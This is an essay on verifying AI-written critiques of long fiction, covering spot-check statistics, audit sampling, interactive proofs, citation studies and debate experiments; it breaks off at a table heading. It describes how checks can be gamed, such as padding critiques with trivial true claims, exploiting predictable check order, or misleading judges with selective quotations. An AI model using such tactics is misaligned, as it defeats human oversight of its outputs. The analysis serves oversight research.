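This is the best evidence here that recent models can write mostly sound criticisms of long stories, but it has serious weaknesses. The researchers checked the notes themselves, and their results depended on the notes being good, so they may have been tempted to be generous. They didn't know which method had produced a story or which model had written a note, which removes some sources of bias but not that temptation. They also read only the relevant part of each story, so they could have accepted a criticism that a distant chapter shows to be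 wrong.

On Magnet's 100-page stories, the two models wrote an average of 86 notes, of which only about 14 were about the story as a whole. The agreement rate for criticisms of plot and character arcs, which are the hardest for an evaluator to check, could therefore be much lower than the overall rates.

Ho and colleagues did not measure how many faults the models missed, but their counts give some reason to worry. StoryBox, one of the other methods, received 28.9 notes on the whole story at 20 pages and 28.8 at 100 pages. Magnet's count fell from 16.5 to 14.2. A story four or five times as long has more room for mistakes, and Li and colleagues found that the number of detected contradictions rose roughly in line with length. The AI editors may have written about their usual number of notes and then stopped. Or the longer stories may have had no more large-scale faults than the short ones,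 since a story of any length has only one ending.

### What a spot-check can reveal

An evaluator who looks up a critic's claims will soon notice if many of them are wrong, but can't detect low recall this way, because the faults the critic missed aren't in the critique. If a critic performed as well on a novel as ConStory-Checker did in its test, nearly nine in ten of its claims would be right, and the evaluator would have good reason to call it accurate. But the critic would have missed nearly half of the book's contradictions.

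Spot-checks can lead an evaluator to choose a critic that misses more errors. On the short stories in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, about 73% of o1's reports named the right lines, compared with 56% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. An evaluator who checked samples from both would probably prefer o1, but it missed 68% of the planted errors, while Claude missed only 28%. Spot-checks can mislead in the same way when a developer adds a second model to reject weak claims, because the evaluator will see that the remaining claims are better but won't see which true claims the second model rejected.

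Missed faults matter more when the verdict is favourable, because such a verdict depends on the critic having missed nothing important. If a critic gives a novel 4 out of 10 for a list of serious faults, the evaluator can look them up, and the verdict may be justified even if the critic missed others. But a critic that calls a story perfect gives the evaluator no faults to check. When GPT-4 called a story perfect, the raters in the study by Rashkin and colleagues agreed only about 57% of the time.

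An evaluator cannot measure recall from the critic's claims alone. The evaluator could read a chapter closely, list its faults and compare the list with the critique. This is fairly quick, but it will not reveal contradictions between chapters. To test for those, the evaluator could plant an error in a copy of the novel, such as a change in the brother's eye colour in chapter 30, and see whether the critic reports it. If the critic misses several such changes, it is probably missing other contradictions too. Even a critic that finds them all may miss faults that are much harder to find, such as the sister's lack of a motive.

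## How many claims should a reader check?

Checking a critic's claims can show how often the critic is wrong, but it can't reveal the faults the critic missed. If a critique makes 20 claims and four are false, an evaluator who checks five at random has a better than even chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If only one claim is false, five checks will probably miss it, even if the whole verdict depends on it.

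### The odds of drawing a false claim

Suppose a critique makes n claims, f of them are false, and the evaluator checks k claims chosen at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k claims out of n, and C(n − f, k) of those choices contain only true claims. The chance that the sample includes at least one false claim is therefore

1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

A reader who checks five of 20 claims at random has a 72% chance of drawing at least one false claim if four are false. The other 28% is the share of possible samples that contain only true claims (4,368 of 15,504). If only one claim is false, the chance of drawing it is 25%.

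Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, used this formula to work out how many precincts officials should recount after an election. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of 10 corrupted precincts among 400, they would have to recount 103. Rivest assumed that anyone rigging an election would corrupt as few precincts as possible, because random checks are much more likely to catch widespread fraud. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives an example in which each item has a 10% chance of selection. The audit will almost certainly select at least one of fifty bad items, but has only a 10% chance of selecting a lone one.

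The formula gives the chance of drawing a false claim, but the evaluator also has to recognise it as false. Rivest assumed that a recount always gives the right answer. That is reasonable for ballots, but an evaluator can misjudge whether a passage is ironic. Suppose the evaluator recognises a false claim 70% of the time. With four false claims and five checks, the sample contains no false claims 28% of the time, one 47% of the time, two 22% of the time, and three or four the remaining 3%. The evaluator misses the false claim 30% of the time when there is one, and misses both 9% of the time when there are two. Weighting the miss rates by how often each case occurs gives a 44% chance of finding no errors, so the chance of catching at least one falls from 72% to 56%.

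| Claims checked, out of 20 | One false: chance of drawing it | One false: chance of recognising it | Four false: chance of drawing any | Four false: chance of recognising any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 18% | 72% | 56% |
| 10 | 50% | 35% | 96% | 84% |
| 20 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |

The 70% is only an illustration, and the real figure will depend on the kind of error and how carefully the evaluator checks. It also assumes that mistakes are independent, but an evaluator who misses irony may overlook every false claim that depends on it.

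### What a clean sample proves

If an evaluator checks ten random claims from a very large set and finds them all correct, the false rate in the set could still be as high as about 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the formula for this limit, which it applies to small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. After n clean results, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 26% when n is 10. If 26% of the claims were false, ten random checks would all come out clean only 5% of the time. If the evaluator recognises only 70% of false claims, the limit rises to 37%.

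The limit is lower for a short critique, because ten checks cover a large part of it. If ten claims chosen at random from 20 are all correct, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than three of the 20 are false. If the evaluator checks only five and all are correct, the limit is eight, so five checks provide little reassurance.

Evaluators may care more about how likely a critique is to be reliable once it has passed. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate this with Bayes' rule in *More Claims, Less Evidence*. If p is the chance, before any checking, that every claim is true, and q is the chance that an unreliable critique passes, then the chance that a passing critique is reliable is p / (p + (1 − p)q). Suppose an evaluator never overlooks a false claim and initially thinks it equally likely that all 20 claims are true or that four are false. Five clean checks raise the chance that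 all are true from 50% to 78%. If the alternative is one false claim instead of four, the chance rises only to 57%.

A critic can weaken the check by adding claims that are true but trivial, such as that the brother has blue eyes in chapter 2. Bańka and Chudziak consider a text with two false claims and a reader who checks five claims. If the text has 10 claims, the reader misses both false ones 22% of the time. If it has 80, the reader misses both 88% of the time, and a passed check raises the chance that the text is reliable only from 50% to 53%. Raising that chance to 80% would take five checks for the text with 10 claims and 40 for the text with 80.

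Bańka and Chudziak ran simulations with labelled claims from two fact-checking collections, and the results matched the formula. Because the labels served as a perfect checker, the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well people check. They advise checking more claims when a text makes more of them, or limiting the text's length. For critiques, limiting the length is easier, since an evaluator could ask for only the ten criticisms that matter most.

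Checks can also add up over many novels. An evaluator who randomly checks five claims in each of ten critiques by the same critic, and finds no errors, can estimate that fewer than about 6% of the critic's claims are false. If a critic makes one false claim in every 20-claim critique, five checks have a 75% chance of missing it in any one critique, but only a 6% chance of missing it in all ten. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot-checks on AI companies' training and use of their models, notes that the odds for a single round understate how well spot-checking deters cheating.

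Past results are useful only if the new case is similar. A critic that made no mistakes about ten thrillers may still make them about a novel with a lying narrator.

### Random claims or important ones

Random sampling treats all claims as equally important, but a verdict often depends on two or three of them. In the drowned sister critique, the verdict "the plot does not hold together" depends on the claim that the sister dies in chapter 3 and is alive in chapter 31. If that were one of 20 claims, a reader who checked five at random would miss it three times out of four.

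Suppose the verdict depends mainly on three of the 20 claims. The evaluator could check those three and two of the other 17 at random. This guarantees that the evaluator checks any false claim among the three, which would otherwise happen only a quarter of the time. But if all four false claims were among the other 17, the chance of checking at least one of them would fall from 72% to 43%. This is usually a good trade for someone deciding whether to trust the verdict, but a worse one for someone deciding whether to use the critic again, or for an author who plans to act on all 20 criticisms.

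Financial auditors combine the two methods in much the same way. The PCAOB oversees audits of American public companies. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors individually examine any item too important to risk missing and sample from the rest. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, they can't project results from the hand-picked items to the whole set. Likewise, an evaluator who finds that the three main claims are correct has learned little about the other 17, since the critic may be more accurate on the main ones.

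Another option is to check the claims on which two AI judges disagree. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a blind expert review covered 100 claims that an AI verifier had accepted. Of the 11 that a second AI judge had disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89, which were chosen at random. With so few disputed claims, the true error rate among them could be anywhere from 10% to 57%. The same approach seems worth trying on novels, though two models may well agree about a passage that both have misread.

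Whatever the method, the critic must not be able to predict which ordinary claims the evaluator will check. An evaluator who always checks the first five will miss every false claim after them. The formula assumes a random draw. *SciCheck* (2026), which uses spot-checks to detect faked training runs, requires randomness that the party under inspection can't predict. If a tenth of a run is fake, 29 such checks will expose it at least 95% of the time.

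Checking claims in a predictable order can bias the sample even when the critic is honest. If the critic is instructed to put its best-supported claims first, an evaluator who starts at the top will overestimate how well the rest are supported. To avoid this, the evaluator randomly selects the claims to check only after the critic has finished the critique and software has locked the text.

Auditors also worry about predictable checks. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* requires them to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable from year to year, and the trade publication *CFO* reported that the regulator had added random selections to its own inspections of audit firms. Checks don't need to be unpredictable for the claims that a verdict depends on. A critic can easily guess that the evaluator will check these claims, but the evaluator benefits if the critic takes more care over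 them as a result.

### Three depths of check

An evaluator can check a claim by having software search for the quotation, by reading the text around it, or by searching the rest of the book for evidence against the claim. The three differ in cost and in which of the four failures they can catch:

| Depth | Fabrication | Misreading | Selective quotation | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic search for the quotation | Invented quotations, but not invented events | No | No | No |
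| Reading the surroundings | Also events that supposedly happen there | If the correction is nearby | Rarely | No |
| Searching the book for contrary evidence | Also invented events elsewhere | If the search finds the correction | If the search finds the contrary passage | Only by luck |

Software can search the story for every quotation in seconds, so there is no reason to sample when checking only whether the quotations appear in it. The PCAOB lists effective automation as one situation in which auditors might test every item.

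An evaluator who reads 600 words of context around the quoted passage for each of five claims reads 3,000 words, or 2.5% of a 120,000-word novel, in about 12 minutes. Checking all 20 claims this way would take about 46 minutes. A claim about a contradiction takes twice as long because it has two passages to read.

For many critiques, an evaluator could read around every quotation in an hour or two instead of sampling. But that would not expose the false claim about the drowned sister, because the text near the quoted lines in chapters 3 and 31 doesn't mention that she faked her death. If all four false claims in a critique were of this kind, an evaluator who read around the quotations for five random claims would have a 72% chance of checking at least one false claim, but almost no chance of recognising it as false.

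The third depth would expose it. The evaluator looks for a passage that would prove the claim wrong, in this case one in which the sister survives. If the word "sister" occurs 200 times in the novel, reading each sentence that contains it takes about 12 minutes, the same as reading the text around five quotations. One of those sentences should lead the evaluator to chapter 22. The evaluator could also ask a second model for the passage that counts most against the claim, then read that passage in the book. Either search can still miss the decisive scene.

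The evaluator should check most thoroughly the claims that the critique's verdict depends on. For example, they could spend about 12 minutes in total reading the text around the quotes for five random claims, then about 12 minutes on each of three important claims, looking for evidence against it. This would take about 46 minutes, or a tenth of the time needed to read the novel.

Checking a critique's claims does not reliably reveal the faults it missed, no matter how many claims the reader checks. The PCAOB describes an equivalent problem in accounting, where auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for sales that a company failed to record, they might sample its shipping documents instead. Similarly, an evaluator can make their own list of one chapter's faults and compare the critique with it.

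### Checking a critique as an interactive proof

In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true by answering its questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) adapt the idea in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where the prover is a language model defending a claim and the verifier is a person who checks the claim and sometimes makes mistakes.

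In the main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists the requirements that must hold for this to be true, such as that no two sessions with the same speaker overlap. Suppose there are 100 requirements. The organiser draws one at random, asks the model to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if a check fails, and otherwise keeps drawing until enough checks have passed.

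Two error bounds determine how many are enough. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. A schedule with one conflict passes 99 of the 100 possible checks, so q is 0.99, however cleverly the model answers. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly, say 0.9. Together they give the highest chance that a false claim passes a check in practice:

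1 − c(1 − q) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

A false claim therefore passes n checks with probability at most 0.991ⁿ. The organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring this down to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker, and would settle whether the claim is true if the organiser made no mistakes.

The main theorem guarantees that the person will accept a false claim with at most the chosen probability, here 5%, even if the model lies and adapts its answers to earlier questions. A second theorem shows that the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. Each extra check helps protect against false claims but adds another chance of rejecting a true one. If the person checking a critique of a novel had a 10% chance of making a mistake on each check,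 a flawless critique would be guaranteed only a 59% chance of passing five checks, even if the model always answered adequately.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, each check catches a false claim at least 80% of the time and the person is about 98% reliable. Any number of checks from two to 11 then keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 10% and the chance of rejecting a true one below 20%. A random check of one of 20 criticisms is much weaker, because if only one is false, the check misses it 95% of the time (q = 0.95). An evaluator who is right 70% of the time would then need 85 passed checks to reach the 5% target, more than four times the number of criticisms.

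Even those 85 checks would not give the evaluator a guarantee, because repeated checks count as new evidence only if the person has at least a 70% chance of getting each one right, regardless of what happened in the earlier ones. An evaluator who takes Elizabeth Bennet's "charmingly grouped" as a sincere compliment will probably do so again when rereading it. Zhang and colleagues stress that an average success rate is not evidence for this 70% minimum. The minimum must also hold when a model's answers are accurate but arranged to make the check harder.

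A bigger difficulty is that the evaluator of a novel gets the list of claims from the critic. For a schedule, the organiser writes the requirements before the model answers any questions, and any conflict breaks at least one of them. All 20 claims about a novel could be true and the verdict still wrong if the critic left out everything good about the book. The guarantee could therefore cover the truth of the claims, but not a verdict such as "this novel deserves 4 out of 10".

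Many of the claims are also opinions, such as that two pages are too few for the trial, but the model applies only to claims that are definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover creative work or contested judgements.

Their method of choosing questions is still useful for critiques. The verifier can mix random questions with ones prompted by the conversation, as long as the chance of asking a random one is set in advance and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Only the random questions count toward the guarantee, so if they make up a fifth of the organiser's questions, the number of passed checks needed rises from 332 to 1,663. An evaluator who has no guarantee to lose gives up much less by following up on a suspicious answer.

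Nobody has yet tested the procedure with people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second AI model played the verifier, but these left out the prescribed checks and the threshold for acceptance. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones without a change of answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), an earlier paper on the same setup, attributes the poor result to the verifier's lack of subject knowledge. Even a good judge of fiction may have a similar handicap when evaluating a novel, because the answer to a question about the sister may depend on a chapter the evaluator hasn't read.

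## Do quotes help evaluators who can open the text?

A spot-check's accuracy depends on the person doing it, and the calculations above only assumed a 70% recognition rate. In studies where people checked AI-written claims and could open the source, AI critiques helped them find more faults, and precise pointers to the evidence helped them check faster. There is less evidence that quotations make people's judgements more accurate. None of these experiments used a novel, and nobody seems to have run one that does.

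### Eight critiques of a short summary

Saunders and colleagues ran the founding experiment at OpenAI in 2022. Labelers received a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and listed every fault they could find in the summary. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words (2,048 to 3,840 tokens). In an example from the paper, the question is about a story's setting, and the summary describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The king is a character from the video game *Minecraft*, so the critique is that the summary should mention the game.

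Each question had three summaries. The AI model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. For every summary, one labeler worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques by the AI model. The model also estimated how helpful each critique was, and the labeler saw the critiques with these estimates, highest first. The labeler could adopt a critique with one click, edit it or ignore it.

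Labelers who saw critiques reported about 50% more faults and took hardly any longer. The summaries with planted flaws give the clearest results, because their authors knew what was wrong with them. The authors checked whether each labeler had found the planted flaw and judged whether the other reported faults were valid:

| Summaries with planted flaws | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
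| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid faults per summary (implied) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critiques don't seem to have made labelers more gullible, since the share of reported faults that were valid barely changed. But the labelers' lists were longer, so about the same share of errors meant more errors in total. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

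Assisted labelers also did less of the searching themselves. Across all the summaries, they adopted about as many critiques from the model as unassisted labelers found on their own, and edited only 15% of them. Since assistance raised the total number of faults reported by only half, assisted labelers must have found roughly half as many themselves as unassisted labelers did. An evaluator of a novel who relies on a critic's list in the same way is less likely to notice what the critic missed.

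The critiques also lowered the labelers' opinions of the summaries. Labelers found fault with 54% of the AI-written summaries without critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating dropped from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. It's hard to say whether the lower ratings were fairer, because most of the additional faults were minor, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some were nit-picking.

The researchers had first tried a task closer to giving a verdict, in which labelers chose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined opinion of five unassisted labelers as the right answer. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but the improvement from AI critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. The results are therefore better evidence that critiques help people find faults than that they help people judge overall quality.

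### The test of clickable quotations

The critiques in the main experiment had no supporting quotations. In a separate test, described in only a few lines of an appendix, Saunders and colleagues retrained the model to support its critiques with quotations from the passage, the summary or both. When a labeler clicked on a critique, the software highlighted its quotations, and buttons scrolled to them. The quotations saved labelers a little under a minute but did not help them find more faults.

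Even the time saving depended little on which quotations the model chose. Saunders and colleagues also tried highlighting the longest strings of text that a critique and the passage shared, and this saved almost as much time. With such short passages, labelers seem to have needed little more than help finding the right place.

This is the most direct evidence on what quotations add to a critique, and it is discouraging. But Saunders and colleagues reported only the number of faults and the time taken. Quotations can also help labelers see that a criticism is wrong, and a labeler who rejects more bad criticisms will report fewer faults. The appendix gives no figures for how many of the reported faults were valid or how often the quotations supported the critiques.

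Some of the model's critiques of fiction summaries also could not be supported with a quotation. One summary of a story about a couple after an accident said that the woman seemed to be holding on to some anger. The model objected that there was no evidence for this, and a labeler accepted the objection. The model also objected that the story never mentions the man wanting to "oil up the conversation", which the labeler rejected. The labeler had to know the whole story to judge either objection.

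Most of the model's critiques were about something a summary had left out. A quotation from the original text can prove such an omission because it contains the missing fact. A critic who says that a novel leaves something out can't prove it this way, because there is no fuller text to quote.

Quotations would probably save much more time with a novel than with the labelers' passages, which take 6 to 11 minutes to read in full at Brysbaert's average speed. A labeler who doubted a critique could skim the passage for the relevant lines, but finding a line in a novel could take hours if the critic gave no chapter. Highlighting shared strings would not help much, because a claim such as "the sister is alive in chapter 31" shares few words with the line about her letter.

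Quotations could also do more harm in a novel. In the test on short passages, a labeler who suspected a quotation was selective could read the entire passage in a few minutes, which is impossible with a novel. The test therefore probably understates both how much time quotations can save and how badly they can mislead.

### Flaws that a critic recognises but does not explain

Quotations can help only with the faults that a critic mentions. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their model could recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. They had trained the model both to estimate the chance that a summary contained a flaw and to write critiques. To compare these abilities, they had it write two summaries in answer to the same question, then chose between them in two ways:

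- **By recognition:** they kept the summary that the model considered less likely to be flawed.
- **By explanation:** the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and they kept the summary with the less serious fault.

People then judged the chosen summaries. Those chosen by recognition were better, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. When people saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, they chose better summaries, though apparently still not as good as those chosen using the model's own estimates.

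The gap's size and direction depended on the task. It also appeared in a type of logic puzzle, but choosing by explanation worked better for addition problems and reading-comprehension questions. On those tasks, software checked the critiques against the right answers, so the model could benefit from a lucky guess.

The gap doesn't prove that the model had a particular fault in mind. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often have flaws. A critic could similarly give a novel a low score because its prose resembles that of weak manuscripts. The score might usually be right, but the critic couldn't give the evaluator a good reason for it.

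Requiring a quotation for every claim probably widens the gap. A critic might correctly judge that a novel's dialogue is lifeless but be unable to find a line that proves it. If the evaluator accepts only quote-backed claims, the critic has to drop the complaint or attach a weak quotation to it.

An evaluator could look for such hidden complaints by asking the critic for a score before it writes its claims. If the critic gives the novel 4 out of 10 but then lists only minor mistakes, it may have recognised a serious fault that it couldn't explain, or the score may be baseless. The evaluator can't tell which from the critique, but has good reason to read a chapter or two before accepting the verdict.

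The models in this experiment date from 2022. Current models are much better at explaining themselves in general, but nobody seems to have measured whether they have a similar gap when they judge fiction.

### How much time precise evidence saves

Later studies compared precise citations with vaguer ones or none. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order used by GopherCite, which wrote a claim and then looked for a quotation. The newer system first selects relevant phrases from the source documents, then groups those that belong in the same sentence. It writes each sentence from its group, so the phrases can serve as the sentence's citations.

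Slobodkin and colleagues compared this system with one that cited whole documents. Both systems wrote summaries of several documents and answered questions, and paid annotators checked whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

| | Whole documents cited | Phrases cited |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: cited text per sentence | 844 tokens | 75 tokens |
| Summaries: average checking time | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
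| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 89% | 80% |
| Answers: cited text per sentence | 2,153 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Answers: average checking time | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Answers: sentences fully supported | 88% | 94% |

The phrases cut checking time by about half for summaries and two-fifths for answers. The amount of cited text fell much further, by a factor of 11 for summaries and 45 for answers. Annotators probably skimmed the whole documents, and they still had to decide whether a short phrase supported the sentence. An evaluator of a novel would therefore gain a lot from having a quotation instead of a chapter number, but little from trimming a quotation that is already short.

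In the summaries, cited phrases were more likely than whole documents to leave part of a sentence unsupported. Of the 109 sentences that annotators judged not fully supported, about 42% had partial support. The missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited phrase or the one next to it, which is another reason to show evaluators some of the surrounding text.

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, also measured whether people caught errors. They had GPT-4 write reports on basketball games from tables of statistics, linking numbers in the report to cells in the table. They chose five accurate reports and made flawed copies of each by replacing one linked number with a slightly different one. Sixty people then judged whether each of four reports, two with links and two without, was correct. They earned a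 bonus for right answers.

With links, people took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they found no more errors and were no more accurate. In the flawed reports, a link presumably led to a cell that contained the number in the report but belonged to a different player or statistic. If so, the error was much like a real quotation that doesn't support its claim, and people still had to notice the mismatch themselves.

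The study also shows why matching text is a poor substitute for a critic's own locators. In 20 ordinary reports, over 99% of GPT-4's links led to the right cell. When the researchers instead used software to search the tables for matching values, at most 46% of the links were right, presumably because the same number can appear in many cells. Names and common phrases would cause the same problem in a novel.

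These savings may not carry over to fiction. The annotators in the study of phrases needed less than a minute on average, while Kim and colleagues' readers took more than five minutes per claim, including written comments. Those readers also had to think about characters' motives and relationships, which a locator does not speed up.

### Do people check the citations?

The people in these studies were paid to check, but others may believe a claim just because evidence comes with it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to at most three sentences.

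Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations came from a web search for pages relevant to the answer. For others, they came from searches for earlier participants' questions, so they were usually irrelevant. Each citation was only a number in brackets that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures are weak evidence for that. They estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that the effect of random ones was 0.27 points smaller, which leaves an increase of about 0.13 points. With roughly 870 answers with random citations, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the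 differences look more certain than they are.

Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. "Checking" meant only moving the mouse over a citation's number to see the address, so the share of people who opened and read a page was probably lower. People with five citations were more likely to check at least once than people with one (58% against 25%), though five numbers are also easier to hover over by accident.

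People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they already have doubts. If so, evaluators who choose when to check will rarely look up a false claim that sounds plausible. This is another reason to pick some of the claims to check at random.

People who checked a random citation did not trust later answers significantly less. They may not have noticed that the citation was irrelevant, or may have thought the answer was right anyway. This is worrying for spot-checks, which work only if finding a bad claim makes evaluators more doubtful about the claims they haven't checked.

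The participants had little reason to be careful, since their ratings had no consequences and many probably knew the answers to their own questions. Someone hired to judge a novel would probably check more often, and can read a quotation without hovering over anything. But an organisation that relies on spot-checks shouldn't assume that evaluators do them. Software could record which passages each evaluator opens, or block a verdict until they have opened the selected ones.

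### Evidence before the verdict

Other information shown alongside quotations may matter as much to an evaluator as the quotations. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people fact-checking AI-written text with an AI assistant. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, its confidence and its label for the claim. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

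Software could apply this to a critique by hiding the score and the critic's confidence until the evaluator has read the quotations. It can't hide the claims, because the evaluator needs to know what the quotations are supposed to prove. But a claim such as "the sister dies in chapter 3 and is alive in chapter 31" influences how the evaluator reads the two passages. A neutral question, such as "Is the sister alive at the end of chapter 3?", might reduce this influence, though nobody seems to have tested it on fiction.

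Another approach is to show evidence for and against a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for checking AI-written answers about scientific research. The tool splits a sentence into claims and shows how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict each one. A reader can click on an excerpt to see it highlighted in the paper, with a short explanation of how it relates to the claim. If the excerpt cites another paper, the reader can sometimes open the relevant excerpts from that paper too.

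Fifteen people, mostly doctoral and medical students, spent ten minutes examining one claim with the new tool and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the cited papers and link to passages in them. After each task, they rewrote the claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored the rewritten claims. The average score for factual correctness was 4.1 with the new tool and 3.1 with the chatbot. For faithfulness to the evidence, the averages were 4.0 and 2.9.

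This is the best sign in these studies that excerpts can improve people's understanding as well as their speed. But it comes from 15 people, two claims and one grader, and the tool combined so many features that the excerpts may not explain all of the improvement. Participants also remembered much more of the evidence after using the tool, but the researchers had chosen the memory test items from the tool's own list of excerpts, which favoured the tool.

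Only seven of the 15 participants used the filter for excerpts that directly contradicted the claim. Still, one said that with the chatbot, "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective". An evaluator of a novel would have the same problem unless the software showed contrary passages automatically.

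## Can real quotes mislead a judge who has not read the story?

They can. In the experiments closest to this problem, judges answer questions about a story they cannot read, with help from an adviser who has read it and can quote from it. In one, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, even though software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges did better when a second adviser argued for the other answer and could quote what the first had left out.

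### Consultancy and debate

Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. A question counts as hard if most people got it wrong after 45 seconds with the text but people with unlimited time got it right. Researchers usually keep only the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right about half the time.

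In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's evidence. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

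*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. So is an evaluator with a single AI critique. The experiments are harsher than the evaluator's situation in two ways, because a real critic isn't instructed to be wrong half the time and the evaluator can open the novel. But the novel is 24 times as long as a QuALITY story, so a decisive passage is much harder to find.

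### Early experiments with arguments

In the earliest of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with only 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material.

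At Brysbaert's average speed, a person reads about 390 words in 90 seconds, which is 8% of a 5,000-word story. Reading the same share of a 120,000-word novel would take about 36 minutes, so these workers were in a similar position to an evaluator doing a spot-check.

With the story alone, they chose the right answer 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. With excerpts for both answers, they were right 72% to 74% of the time. Adding the arguments lowered this slightly, to between 68% and 72%.

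Letting the writers answer each other didn't help judges either. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by much the same team, added a round of counter-arguments with their own excerpts. Sixteen judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 75% of the time when they saw only the excerpts and 72% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rewarding judges for abstaining when unsure made them abstain more often, but the arguments still didn't help.

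One question asks what an alien ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived "in a damaged condition". The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it included the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

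These results are weaker evidence against using an opposing critic than they seem. Even the judges who saw no arguments had excerpts chosen to support each answer, so the experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations for both sides. They didn't test whether a judge does better with quotations for both sides than with quotations for only one.

In the 90-second experiment, workers who saw arguments as well as excerpts were also about 4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra excerpt supporting it. Some of those excerpts may have been good evidence, but a critic could exploit this tendency by adding quotations that prove little. Giving opposing critics the same number of quotations would prevent that.

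### One adviser or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with advice from a single consultant, which the earlier experiments had not done. Judges saw only the passages of the story that advisers quoted. The advisers included 12 students from New York University's debate team. In each round of a debate, each adviser could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. A consultant had twice as much space, so that judges saw similar amounts of text in both arrangements. The judge decided when to stop and gave a probability for each answer.

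*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human advisers with GPT-4 Turbo. Software searched the story for each quotation and labelled it verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. To make the advisers more persuasive, another model picked the best of 16 attempts at each argument. Human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

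The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in the two experiments:

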